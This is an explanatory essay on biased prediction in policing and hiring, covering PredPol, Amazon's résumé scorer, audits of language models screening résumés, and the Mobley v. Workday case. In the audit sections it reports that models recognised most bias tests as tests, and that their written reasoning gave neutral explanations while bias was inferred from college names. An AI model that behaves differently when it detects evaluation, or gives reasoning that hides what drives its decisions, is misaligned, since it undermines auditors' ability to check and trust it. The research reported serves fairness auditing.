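The strongest field evidence in PredPol's favour comes from Los Angeles, where Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) tested the algorithm for *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) later used arrest records from that trial to look for racial bias in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*

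The trial took place in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the algorithm and a human analyst separately chose 20 boxes in each division where they expected burglary, car theft or theft from vehicles. The researchers randomly picked which map officers would receive, and officers didn't know who or what had chosen the boxes. Adding the three divisions together, and adjusting for an unequal number of days in one of them, gives these results:

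| | Analysts' maps | Algorithm's maps |
|---|---|---|
| All arrests in the divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black / Latino / white share | 41% / 45% / 14% | 41% / 46% / 13% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black / Latino / white share | 49% / 40% / 12% | 56% / 34% / 10% |

The algorithm made almost no difference to who was arrested across whole divisions, but arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled. The Black share of those arrests also rose, though the difference was not statistically significant when the researchers compared arrests within each division. The analysts' boxes had only 169 arrests, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate change.

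Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to better forecasts. The algorithm's boxes had 3,672 recorded crimes, compared with 1,699 in the analysts' boxes, and arrests per recorded crime were similar in both. This explanation is plausible, but if the extra patrols led officers to record more crimes, dividing arrests by recorded crimes would hide part of the patrols' effect.

The trial compared the algorithm with human analysts, who may have had biases of their own. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show whether the arrests were biased in the first place. It also wasn't a good test of a long-term feedback loop, because police used the algorithm's maps on some days and the analysts' maps on others, chosen at random, and both sets of maps drew on the same division's crime history. Two of the paper's three authors were co-founders and directors of PredPol, as the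 published version discloses.

### Where the forecasts fell

The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo found millions of PredPol's forecasts on an unsecured server. The Markup analysed 5.9 million of them from 38 US cities and counties, using census areas that usually have 600 to 3,000 residents. In 32 of the 38 places, the most targeted areas had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the place as a whole. In 28 places, the least targeted areas had a higher share of white residents.

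PredPol made 12,187 forecasts in less than two years for one area of Jacksonville, Texas, that had 1,810 residents. The company said the police had set up too many shifts and so received repeated forecasts.

PredPol's chief executive said that areas received more forecasts because their residents reported more crime. The Markup's data are good evidence that the forecasts directed attention towards Black, Latino and poorer neighbourhoods. But they include no independent measure of crime, so they can't show whether the chief executive was right, or how much of that attention was out of proportion to actual crime.

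A study led by one of PredPol's founders had already estimated that the company's forecasts would have brought Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrolling as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers found a way to reduce the gap that made the forecasts somewhat less accurate, though they thought the adjusted forecasts might still be better than an analyst's. The company did not adopt the change, saying it would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. It also did not send the study to its police customers.

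### How often the forecasts were right

The Markup could test accuracy only in Plainfield, New Jersey, where police had provided records of their patrols. Fewer than 100 of 23,631 forecasts matched a reported crime in type, place and time, a success rate of less than half a percent.

That figure makes the software look worse than it was, because PredPol made far more forecasts than there were crimes to predict. According to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), it produced 80 forecasts a day in Plainfield, where police recorded only 336 crimes of the relevant types in 297 days. If each crime could match only one forecast, even perfect software would have been right about 1.4% of the time. A more informative measure is the share of crimes PredPol anticipated, which was only 34 of 336, or 10%. The Markup judged this slightly better than choosing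 locations at random. A list of well-known trouble spots might have done as well, since reported crime tends to cluster on a small number of blocks.

The evidence that the forecasts reduced crime is also weak. In the Los Angeles trial, recorded crime fell by an average of 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm did better. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* describes a randomised trial of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, which found no meaningful drop in property crime.

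### Why police forces stopped using PredPol

Most departments that explained why they stopped using predictive policing software cited its cost or limited usefulness. Los Angeles ended its use of PredPol in April 2020, and BuzzFeed News reported that the police chief attributed the decision to the pandemic's effect on the city's finances, not to activists' concerns. The department had used the software for eight years without being able to measure its effect on crime, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*.

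Of the 13 departments that replied to The Markup in 2021, 11 no longer used the forecasts. The West Springfield department said it didn't need to pay for information its officers already had. Police in Decatur, Georgia, still liked the software and said it helped them patrol efficiently. Only the department in Elgin, Illinois, directly expressed concern about the racial and economic disparities.

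When Geolitica closed, the police technology company SoundThinking hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to SoundThinking's own patrol-planning product. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's crime-prediction code. But it had bought another predictive policing product, HunchLab, in 2018.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime, but the ban does not cover forecasts about places. In August 2025, the British government announced plans to build a map of England and Wales by 2030 that would use AI to forecast where crime is likely to happen.

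### When biased searches favour the group police target

Biased policing doesn't always produce a model biased against the same group. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that a model predicting whether a search will find contraband, such as drugs or an illegal weapon, can instead favor that group.

Suppose police stop 100 Black and 100 white pedestrians who look identical in the records. In each group, 20 people behave suspiciously, and 10 of them carry contraband. Of the other 80, 4 carry contraband, so the true carrying rate is 14% in both groups. Officers notice suspicious behaviour but don't record it. They search white pedestrians only if they behave suspiciously, but they search every Black pedestrian.

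The searches find contraband on 10 of the 20 white people searched and 14 of the 100 Black people searched. A model trained on the results will predict a 50% risk for white pedestrians and a 14% risk for Black pedestrians. The officers' bias has made the model favour Black pedestrians, because the data for white pedestrians include only the most suspicious people. With a different label, the result changes:

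| What the model predicts | Black pedestrians | White pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, using only people who were searched | 14% | 50% |
| Whether police search the person | 100% | 20% |
| Whether police search the person and find contraband | 14% | 10% |

The last two models use everyone police stopped. The third counts anyone police did not search as having no contraband. Arrest records have the same fault when a model treats everyone without an arrest as innocent. More searches then produce more recorded offenders, and the model inherits the officers' bias. PredPol's formula treats places similarly, because a street where police discover no crime adds nothing to its forecast, even if they never went there.

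Rambachan and Roth call the first result "bias reversal", and it requires several conditions. The model must be trained only on people whom police searched, and officers must use relevant information that is missing from the data. Their bias must be a lower threshold for searching one group. They must not plant evidence or ignore what they find when they record the results. The model's inputs must include each person's race or allow it to be inferred. If race can be only partly inferred, the effect may go in either direction.

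The result compares more biased officers with less biased ones, so it does not prove that any particular model is fair. In the example, the model greatly overestimates white pedestrians' risk, and a police force that relied on it would search the wrong people.

The researchers tested their theory on New York City's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. They hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model and removed some searches from the data to simulate different levels of bias. As the simulated bias against Black pedestrians increased, models trained on the results of searches placed fewer of them in the top half of predicted risk, while models trained to predict the search itself, or a search that found contraband, placed more of them there. The simulation illustrates how the choice of label affects who is ranked as high risk,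 but it used only people whom officers had chosen to search, so it can't show what officers would have found on everyone else.

The same reasoning applies when bias leads to fewer records. If a manager hires Black applicants only when they seem exceptionally good, those hired will tend to perform well, and a model trained on employees' performance will favour Black applicants. A model trained to predict the manager's hiring decisions will instead copy the manager's bias.

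## Hiring models trained on past hiring decisions

Managers' past hiring decisions are the easiest label for an employer to find, because its files show whom it hired and rejected. Amazon's abandoned résumé scorer is the usual example of what can go wrong when a model learns from such files, although the public account doesn't specify what label the model was trained to predict.

### Amazon's résumé scorer

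In 2014, Amazon began building software to give job applicants one to five stars, and it set up a team in Edinburgh for the work, according to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters article based on five anonymous sources. One source said the company wanted to feed in 100 résumés, get back the best five and hire those people. The team created 500 models, each for a particular type of job and location, and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from past résumés. The training data were résumés that people, mostly men, had sent to Amazon over ten years.

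By 2015, the company had realised that the scores for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to programming skills that most applicants listed, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

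Engineers edited the models to make them neutral to the terms they had found. Dastin's sources said this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't sort people in other discriminatory ways. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias, but also because the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with almost random results. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

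Dastin reports that Amazon's models learned from patterns in résumés but does not say what outcome they predicted, so his report does not establish the common claim that they copied Amazon's past hiring decisions. If the label was whom Amazon had hired, past discrimination could explain the penalty. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) points out that a model can learn the same penalty from fair labels if its inputs omit relevant information. Suppose that Amazon had rated everyone's programming fairly, that the men in its data had more years of practice on average, and that the model's inputs did not include those years. The word "women's" would then help the model predict ratings, and the model would mark down even a woman with long experience if her résumé contained the word. Adding years of practice to the inputs might solve that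 problem, but a better label would not.

### Why deleting a word leaves the penalty in place

A résumé holds many weak clues to a person's sex, and a model has a reason to use them whenever its labels are biased. Suppose past raters took one point off every woman's score. A model that has never seen anyone's sex predicts the average past score of people with similar résumés, which is

expected merit − chance that the résumé belongs to a woman

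Suppose a hiring model trained on past decisions takes off one point multiplied by the chance that the applicant is a woman. If a résumé mentions a women's chess club, that chance might be 95%, so the model takes off 0.95 points. With the phrase deleted, the other words might still imply an 80% chance, and the model takes off 0.8. An engineer who checks the phrase will find that it no longer has any effect, but most of the penalty remains, spread over thousands of weights that are each too small to notice. A man whose résumé reads like a typical woman's also loses points.

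The harm from a biased label should therefore depend on how well the other inputs predict the protected attribute. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* tested this on seven datasets. To measure the strength of the proxy features, the researchers trained a second model to predict the protected attribute from the other inputs and calculated its AUC, which they call sAUC. A higher sAUC means the other inputs reveal more about the protected attribute.

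The researchers then added label bias to the training data. In the disadvantaged group, they took people with the label that brings a benefit, such as good credit or a diagnosis that leads to treatment, and switched some of them to the opposite label. They left the test data alone. The gap in the table is the difference between the two groups in the share of people with the beneficial label whom the model correctly identified, in percentage points. These are five of the eight comparisons:

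| Outcome (attribute) | sAUC | Gap with original labels | Gap with 20% switched | Gap with all switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease on chest X-rays (sex) | 0.998 | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| High income (sex) | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| Good credit (age) | 0.79 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| No reoffending, COMPAS data (race) | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment (race) | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Switching a fifth of the labels widened the gap considerably when the inputs predicted people's sex almost perfectly. In the COMPAS and employment data, where the proxies were weak, the gap did not change significantly even when the researchers switched every beneficial label in the disadvantaged group.

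Those last two results are less reassuring than they look, because the model couldn't tell the groups apart and applied what it learned from the bad labels to both, so it also missed more people in the advantaged group. An employer with such a model would see similar treatment of the two groups but worse predictions for everyone. The experiments also treated the original labels as correct, although in the COMPAS data those labels are arrest records.

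Removing the strongest proxy features from the income data one at a time reduced the damage done by the switched labels. Thorough deletion can therefore help, but it also removes any useful information those features carried. Adding more people from the disadvantaged group is less promising, because leaving that group out of the training data usually made little difference to the gap. When a fifth of the group's beneficial labels were wrong, leaving it out made the gap slightly smaller in six of the eight comparisons, though most of those differences were within the normal variation between runs. If biased raters had scored Amazon's applicants, adding more women's résumés scored by the same raters would not have fixed the models.

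### Learning about people the firm would not have interviewed

Job performance would often be a better label than a manager's decision, but a firm can observe it only for people it hired. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studied 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants after reading their résumés, and 90% of interviews did not lead to a hire. Of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data, only 296 had a performance rating.

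Li and colleagues therefore trained their models only on applicants who had been interviewed, to predict whether the company would hire them. Some vendors instead predict whom the recruiter will interview, or count everyone the recruiter rejected as a failure. As in the police-search example, those labels copy the bias of whoever made the first decision. Li and colleagues' label still depends on managers' opinions, but only after the managers have met the applicant.

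A model with this label also keeps choosing people who resemble past successes, so the employer never learns how others would have done, much as the patrol in the 30-day example never visits district B. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler who always plays the machine that has paid best so far may never discover a better one.

The researchers compared two models with the same starting data. The standard model interviews the people with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring model adds a bonus for applicants unlike those it has seen, giving each person a score of

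predicted chance + 1.96 × √[(*x* − *x̄*)ᵀ *V*⁻¹ (*x* − *x̄*)]

Here *x* is the person's list of characteristics, *x̄* is the average list, and *V* measures how much each characteristic varies in the training data and how many cases there are. The square root is large for people with unusual characteristics and shrinks as the training data includes more people like them.

For example, suppose the only input is whether someone studied philosophy, and 10 of 1,000 past interviewees did. The square root is 0.31 for a philosophy graduate and 0.003 for anyone else, so the model will choose more philosophy graduates even if their predicted chances are lower. After it has seen 90 more of them, the square root for philosophy graduates falls to 0.10. If they turn out to be weak candidates, their predicted chances fall as well and the model stops choosing them.

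Both models picked as many people as the recruiters had interviewed in 2018 and early 2019. About 13% of applicants in that period were Black or Hispanic.

| | Recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Women's share of those chosen | 34% | 41% | 38% |
| Share the company would hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The standard model more than halved the Black and Hispanic share while tripling the number of hires per interview, so a company that looked only at efficiency would consider it a success. The exploring model's rate of hires per interview was five points lower, but it chose nearly six times as many Black and Hispanic applicants as the standard model. Both did far better than the recruiters, whose preferences had almost no relation to which interviewees the company hired.

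The hiring figures for the two models are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the applicants the models chose. Li and colleagues filled the gaps with the results of similar applicants whom it did interview. This works only if recruiters weren't screening people on something missing from the data. Li and colleagues could check this because the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random. Applicants who got past strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those who got past lenient ones, so the recruiters probably weren't using information missing from the data to spot good candidates.

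A live trial could turn out differently. The models in the study could learn only from applicants whom recruiters had also chosen to interview. Li and colleagues found no reports of companies using an exploring model. The bonuses also shrink over time, so the higher share of Black and Hispanic applicants would last only if those applicants did well enough in interviews.

The exploring model in the table used race and sex as inputs, which is legally risky for an employer. When the researchers removed them, hiring results fell slightly and the Black and Hispanic share dropped from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure. The Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Asian applicants were common in the data but had less common education and work histories, so they looked more unusual once race was no longer an input. Removing race and sex changed which groups received the bonus but did not make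 the model neutral between groups.

### Language models that read résumés

Many employers now use language models to read applications. These models learned mainly from a very large body of text rather than from one firm's hiring records. Their developers then trained them further to behave in certain ways, so any bias could come from either stage.

Researchers usually look for bias by giving the model applications that are identical except for the name. The method comes from field experiments on employers. In one, large US companies received about 83,000 applications, and those with distinctively white names had a reply rate about two percentage points higher than those with distinctively Black names.

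In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) repeated that design with 14 models. They built 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs and asked each model whether to offer the applicant a telephone interview. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, chose to interview applicants with white names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the 13 models released from 2024 onwards significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and seven of those results remained significant after correction for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most newer models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

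Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to make models behave well reversed the bias. That is plausible, but GPT-3.5 was the only model tested from before 2024, so the evidence for a reversal between generations depends heavily on one model. Two of the newer OpenAI models also differed, with GPT-4o-mini favouring Black names by 0.61 points and GPT-5.4-mini showing no clear racial gap.

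#### Adding details about the job

Most audits give the models short, artificial instructions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added details an employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. They tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and always told them not to discriminate. With the simple instructions, the models showed little bias. With the added details, gaps in interview rates reached 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female applicants.

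Removing names from résumés did not prevent bias. Karvonen and Marks added membership in a college alumni group to anonymous résumés. The models treated applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, differently from those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The models' written reasoning contained only neutral explanations, so an employer who read it would not have found the bias.

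Because instructions failed, the researchers changed the models' internal calculations. They recorded the numbers a model computes while reading texts about Black and white people, and took the difference between the two averages as a "race direction". When the model later read a résumé, they moved its numbers to the midpoint along that direction for every applicant. They did the same for sex. The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5, including in the college test, which supports the view that the models were inferring race from the college. The method lowered some models' scores on a general knowledge test by up to 3.7%. It also requires access to a model's internal workings, which an employer renting a commercial model doesn't usually have.

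#### Asking for a salary instead of an interview

A model that favours women for interviews may still suggest paying them less. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and asked five models, most of them older, to estimate a salary. Each model gave estimates in two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Racial differences varied much more between models.

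Besides names and pronouns, the male and female versions differed in how they described the applicant, with words such as "decisive" in male versions and "empathetic" in female ones. In a further test with 300 résumés and four models, Keita and colleagues separated the effect of this wording from that of the name, title and pronouns. A male name, title and pronouns raised the salary in three models for the ordinary role, by 1.2% to 1.5%, but in only one model for the senior role. Male-coded wording raised it in all four models for both roles, by 1.0% to 2.9%. Like the verbs that Amazon's models favoured, this wording would remain on a résumé after an employer removed the name.

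Results for DeepSeek models show how much the task can matter. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, one model favoured women for interviews by 2.12 points, whereas in the salary test one estimated salaries about 2% higher for men, though the two studies may have used different versions. The direction of bias can vary even within the same kind of task. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by An and colleagues in which a GPT model scored about 361,000 résumés and gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men.

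Some employers use language models only to summarise résumés or search for suitable people. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that changing an applicant's apparent race led to meaningful differences in summaries more often than changing gender did. Search results sometimes changed just as much after edits unrelated to demographics, so part of what looks like bias may be general instability. Instability can still harm applicants, since *Bias in the Tails* (2026) links differences between summaries for people with different names to disagreement in later hiring scores.

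#### Effects of the test itself

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether an audit's question format could explain such conflicts. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. The researchers fixed their main test in advance, and none of 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was significant after correction. In hiring, Black applicants' ratings were 0.047 points higher than white applicants', and the difference in shortlisting was 0.2 points, within the range of chance.

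The researchers found that auditing a model by showing it the same application under several names reveals little about how it would treat applicants who really differ. The models ranked all the applicants equal every time, but they also did this when the applications differed only in a hobby. When asked what such a request was for, they described it as a test of bias 89% of the time. When the researchers hid the comparison by mixing in applications of varying quality, the models mentioned a bias test only 2% of the time, and the rankings still showed no racial gap in hiring.

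The order in which applicants were listed affected their ranking at least as much as race did. The applicant listed first gained 0.11 places, about twice the largest racial effect on the same measure, although the data are also consistent with the two effects being equal.

Vohra and Ravikiran's results don't disprove the earlier ones. They used only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision and short instructions, without the company details that brought out bias in Karvonen and Marks's tests. They also combined the results of five models, which can hide a gap in one of them. Gao and colleagues' larger audit found that one of those five, Qwen3.5-397B, favoured Black names by about one point. An employer can't rely on an audit that used a different model, prompt or task, and it should expect its own result to change when it updates any of them.

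### Scoring applicants on a rubric first

Isley and colleagues propose using a language model to describe applicants but not to decide who is best. Experts first write a rubric, a list of what they consider relevant. The language model scores each application on every item, and a simple statistical model then predicts the overall evaluation from those scores.

The researchers tested this on 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had given each applicant between 4 and 20 points, which the researchers treated as the truth. They then created biased labels by adding an average of *b* points to men's scores and subtracting the same from women's, with *b* ranging from 0 to 2.5. This let them check each model against the original scores.

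The usual alternative to a rubric is a text embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a document. Embeddings keep a lot of information that is irrelevant to hiring. From the embeddings of these applications, a model could predict an applicant's gender with an AUC of 0.996. After the researchers replaced names, pronouns and other obvious clues with neutral wording, the AUC was still 0.813. A model that predicted gender from the rubric scores had an AUC of 0.617.

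To measure bias, they rewrote each application with male and then female cues and compared the predictions. They proved that the average advantage of the male version is

*m* + 2*b* × *d*

where *m* is the model's bias when it learns from the true scores, and *d* is how far the switch from female to male cues raises the estimated chance that the applicant is a man. For the embeddings, *d* was 0.91 and *m* was −0.64. If *b* is 1, the model gives the male version about 1.2 extra points, and if *b* is 2.5, about 3.9. If the inputs gave no clue to gender, *d* would be zero and the model could not pass on this kind of label bias at all.

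The negative value of *m* means the embedding model slightly favoured women even when it learned from the true scores. Models with more information about applicants showed almost no such bias, so the admissions officers were probably not the cause. More likely, the embeddings missed some relevant quality more common among women, and the model used gender as a proxy for it. Isley and colleagues suggest the same mechanism for Amazon's models, but in the opposite direction.

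The researchers worked with admissions staff to write a 396-item rubric covering areas such as coursework, grades, work experience and recommendation letters, which OpenAI's GPT-5 models used to score applicants. The researchers then admitted the top 20% of applicants under each method. With the embeddings, the share of women fell almost to zero as *b* approached 2.5, and the admitted students' true scores fell too. The rubric model showed almost no bias at any value of *b*, and its admitted classes were the most gender-balanced and had the highest true scores.

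Other corrections worked less well. Making every embedding feature uncorrelated with gender moved the admitted class towards the applicants' gender balance, even though the women were better qualified on average. Averaging the predictions for the male and female versions of each application removed the measured bias by definition, but it admitted far fewer women than the rubric did, because it also cancelled women's small advantage, which had been a proxy for the missing quality.

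Adding the embeddings to the rubric scores made the model better at predicting the biased labels but worse at predicting the true scores. This result is expected from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' work on the "kitchen sink" approach. A rubric gives developers a practical way to choose which inputs to keep.

The test favoured the method. Staff at the same programme supplied both the rubric and the scores used as the truth, so the rubric probably included the qualities that earned high scores. An employer whose managers disagree about what makes a good employee would find it harder to write such a rubric. The bias was also simulated and depended only on gender, which the rubric mostly hides.

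Real raters may instead overvalue something that belongs on the rubric. In another simulation, Isley and colleagues gave extra points to applicants with degrees in economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric model still gave the male and female versions of an application the same score, and it admitted more balanced classes than the embedding model. But the quality of those classes fell as the extra points increased, because the rubric listed applicants' degrees and the model learned to give them too much weight.

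## The Workday lawsuit and the law on biased hiring software

Isley and colleagues could measure bias because they had every application, every score and the model itself, whereas a rejected applicant usually has only a short email. Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination in February 2023. He says that employers using Workday's software have turned him down more than 100 times since 2017. *Mobley v. Workday* is the best-known American test of whether a software company can be liable for biased hiring, but after nearly four years no court has decided whether Workday's software is biased.

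### What the applicants allege

Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college. According to the law firm Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. He was also rejected for a job he was already doing as a contractor.

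He alleges that Workday's tools learn from each employer's current staff and so favour people who resemble them. An application that names Morehouse and a 1995 graduation gives a model clues to his race and age. He also says personality tests disadvantage people with depression. Other applicants have since joined the case and added claims of sex discrimination. One of them says software can infer illness from medical leave.

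Workday denies discriminating. It told HR Dive, a trade publication, that its tools consider only job qualifications and that customers keep full control of hiring. Its Candidate Skills Match feature extracts skills from the job posting and the application, then rates the match as strong, good, fair or low.

A model can infer race even when race is left out of its data, but a tool that only compares two lists of skills may not have learned from past hiring at all. Mobley's allegation that the software learns from current staff mainly concerns another feature, the Workday Assessment Connector. Workday says this feature only links employers to other companies' tools, but it had offered no evidence of that when the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued its *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025).

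A long run of rejections is weak evidence of bias by itself. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If Mobley had that same chance each time, independently, the odds of 100 rejections in a row would be about one in 2,700. If his chance was 2%, perhaps because the jobs attracted many applicants, the odds would be about one in eight. Neither figure separates the effect of the software from the employers' own choices.

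### When a vendor is the employer's agent

Federal employment discrimination law covers employers and their agents. Workday argued that it was neither. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that a company can be an agent if an employer hands it a task that employers traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers handed it such tasks, since he claimed that its software recommended some applicants and rejected others.

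Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses one to sort applicants by age and refuses to interview the older ones, the spreadsheet's maker has taken no part in the decision. Workday would likewise not be liable as an agent for applying criteria that the employer alone chose. Its liability therefore depends on how much of the judgement its software supplies, which could vary between features and customers.

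Lin was concerned that companies could otherwise escape liability by saying they had handed the decision to someone else. Workday says employers have not handed it any decision, because their own recruiters and managers choose whom to reject. Applicants can still sue employers for their own hiring practices, but someone in Mobley's position would have to bring more than 100 separate cases, each with a single rejection as evidence.

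The same ruling dismissed the claims that Workday intended to discriminate, because Mobley had not alleged facts that pointed to intent. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a motion to dismiss asks whether someone would have a legal claim if everything in the complaint were true. The claims that survived met that test, so the ruling is not evidence that Mobley's account is correct.

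In March 2026, Lin held that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees from disparate impact, HR Dive reported. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled the opposite, so this part of the case could fail on appeal. Workday asked to appeal immediately, but Lin refused in July, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

Lin's ruling of June 22, 2026 added claims under California law to the case. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, report that applicants outside California can use the state's employment discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Under that law, Workday can be directly liable for its own part in hiring, even if its customers are not. Lin also let the medical-leave claim proceed. She dismissed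 an Asian American applicant's race claim and a theory based on Workday's use of the tools to hire its own staff because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

### The steps of a disparate-impact case

With the intent claims gone, the case rests on disparate impact, which is unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. The applicant must identify a specific hiring practice and show that it caused a significant disparity between groups. For claims about race or sex, the employer must then prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

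If an applicant proved that an employer's hiring model, trained on its managers' past decisions, selects too few women, the employer would need to show that people with higher scores do the job better. That is difficult when it has performance records only for the people it hired. Evidence that the model accurately predicts whom managers would hire would be a weak defence, because the managers may have been biased.

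An employer that proves necessity can still lose if the applicant identifies a less discriminatory alternative that meets the employer's needs and the employer refuses to adopt it. Isley and colleagues' rubric would be a strong example of such an alternative. An employer could more easily resist Li and colleagues' exploring model, because it produced fewer hires per interview than the standard model. Developers can often find equally accurate models with smaller group differences, but an applicant can't search for such a model without the data.

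Age claims are harder to win because the employer only has to prove that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and the applicant can't defeat that defence just by proposing a better alternative. Workday can use this easier defence against the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined.

### The four-fifths comparison

To look for a disparity, analysts often divide a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. If an employer interviews 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67. Under guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four fifths, or 0.8, is generally evidence of adverse impact. The guidelines treat this as a rule of thumb, and a court can find a disparity when the ratio is above 0.8 or reject one when it is below.

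One weakness is that the ratio ignores the number of applicants. With 100 men and 100 women, a difference as large as 30 interviews against 20 would arise by chance about one time in ten, even if both groups had the same prospects. With 10,000 in each group, interview rates of 30% for men and 25% for women would give a ratio of 0.83 and pass, even though 500 fewer women would get interviews and chance could not plausibly explain the difference.

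The result also depends on whether the analyst counts passes or rejections. If 98% of men and 90% of women pass a screening test, the ratio of pass rates is 0.92, although the test rejects women five times as often as men. A hiring process can also meet the standard at every stage and fail it overall, because three stages with a ratio of 0.85 each give a combined ratio of 0.61.

Combining different jobs can create a disparity that exists in none of them:

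| | Women interviewed | Men interviewed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |
| Job B | 40 of 400 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs | 90 of 500 (18%) | 210 of 500 (42%) | 0.43 |

When an analyst combines results from different jobs, women may do worse overall only because most of them applied for the job with fewer interviews. Combining jobs can also hide a real disparity. The analyst can avoid both errors by comparing applicants within each job and then adding up the differences, but this requires detailed records from every employer.

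A score can have a ratio of 1 and still be unfair if one group is better qualified, just as Black patients in the Optum study were sicker than white patients.

### Why an applicant can rarely prove a disparity

An applicant would need to know every applicant's score and group to calculate any of these ratios. Most applicants don't know their own score, or even whether the employer had turned the scoring on.

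In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused the plaintiffs the two most useful kinds of evidence. One was Workday's own bias-testing data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that Workday could withhold it as confidential legal advice because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to advise the company. Workday had publicly mentioned its testing, but Beeler held that this did not waive the protection.

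Without such protection, a company may avoid looking for bias because its opponents could demand the results. But Workday also told HR Dive that it tests its products rigorously to confirm that they "do not harm protected groups", and outsiders can't use the withheld data to check this claim.

Beeler also declined to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records. Workday stores the records and its contracts allow disclosure under a court order, but she found that it had no legal right to obtain them on demand. The plaintiffs had asked some customers directly, and those customers had referred them to Workday. Beeler did order Workday to produce demographic reports on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire.

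Age is particularly hard to study. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday pointed out in November that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data they obtained did not include it. An analyst could estimate age from graduation years, as Lin suggested in 2025, but many applicants leave those out.

### Whether the applicants can sue together

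Group lawsuits matter here because one person's rejections can't reveal a statistical pattern. In May 2025, Lin provisionally approved a collective action on the age claim. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs through Workday since September 24, 2020, and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend. The software must also have sent that result to the employer or rejected the applicant automatically.

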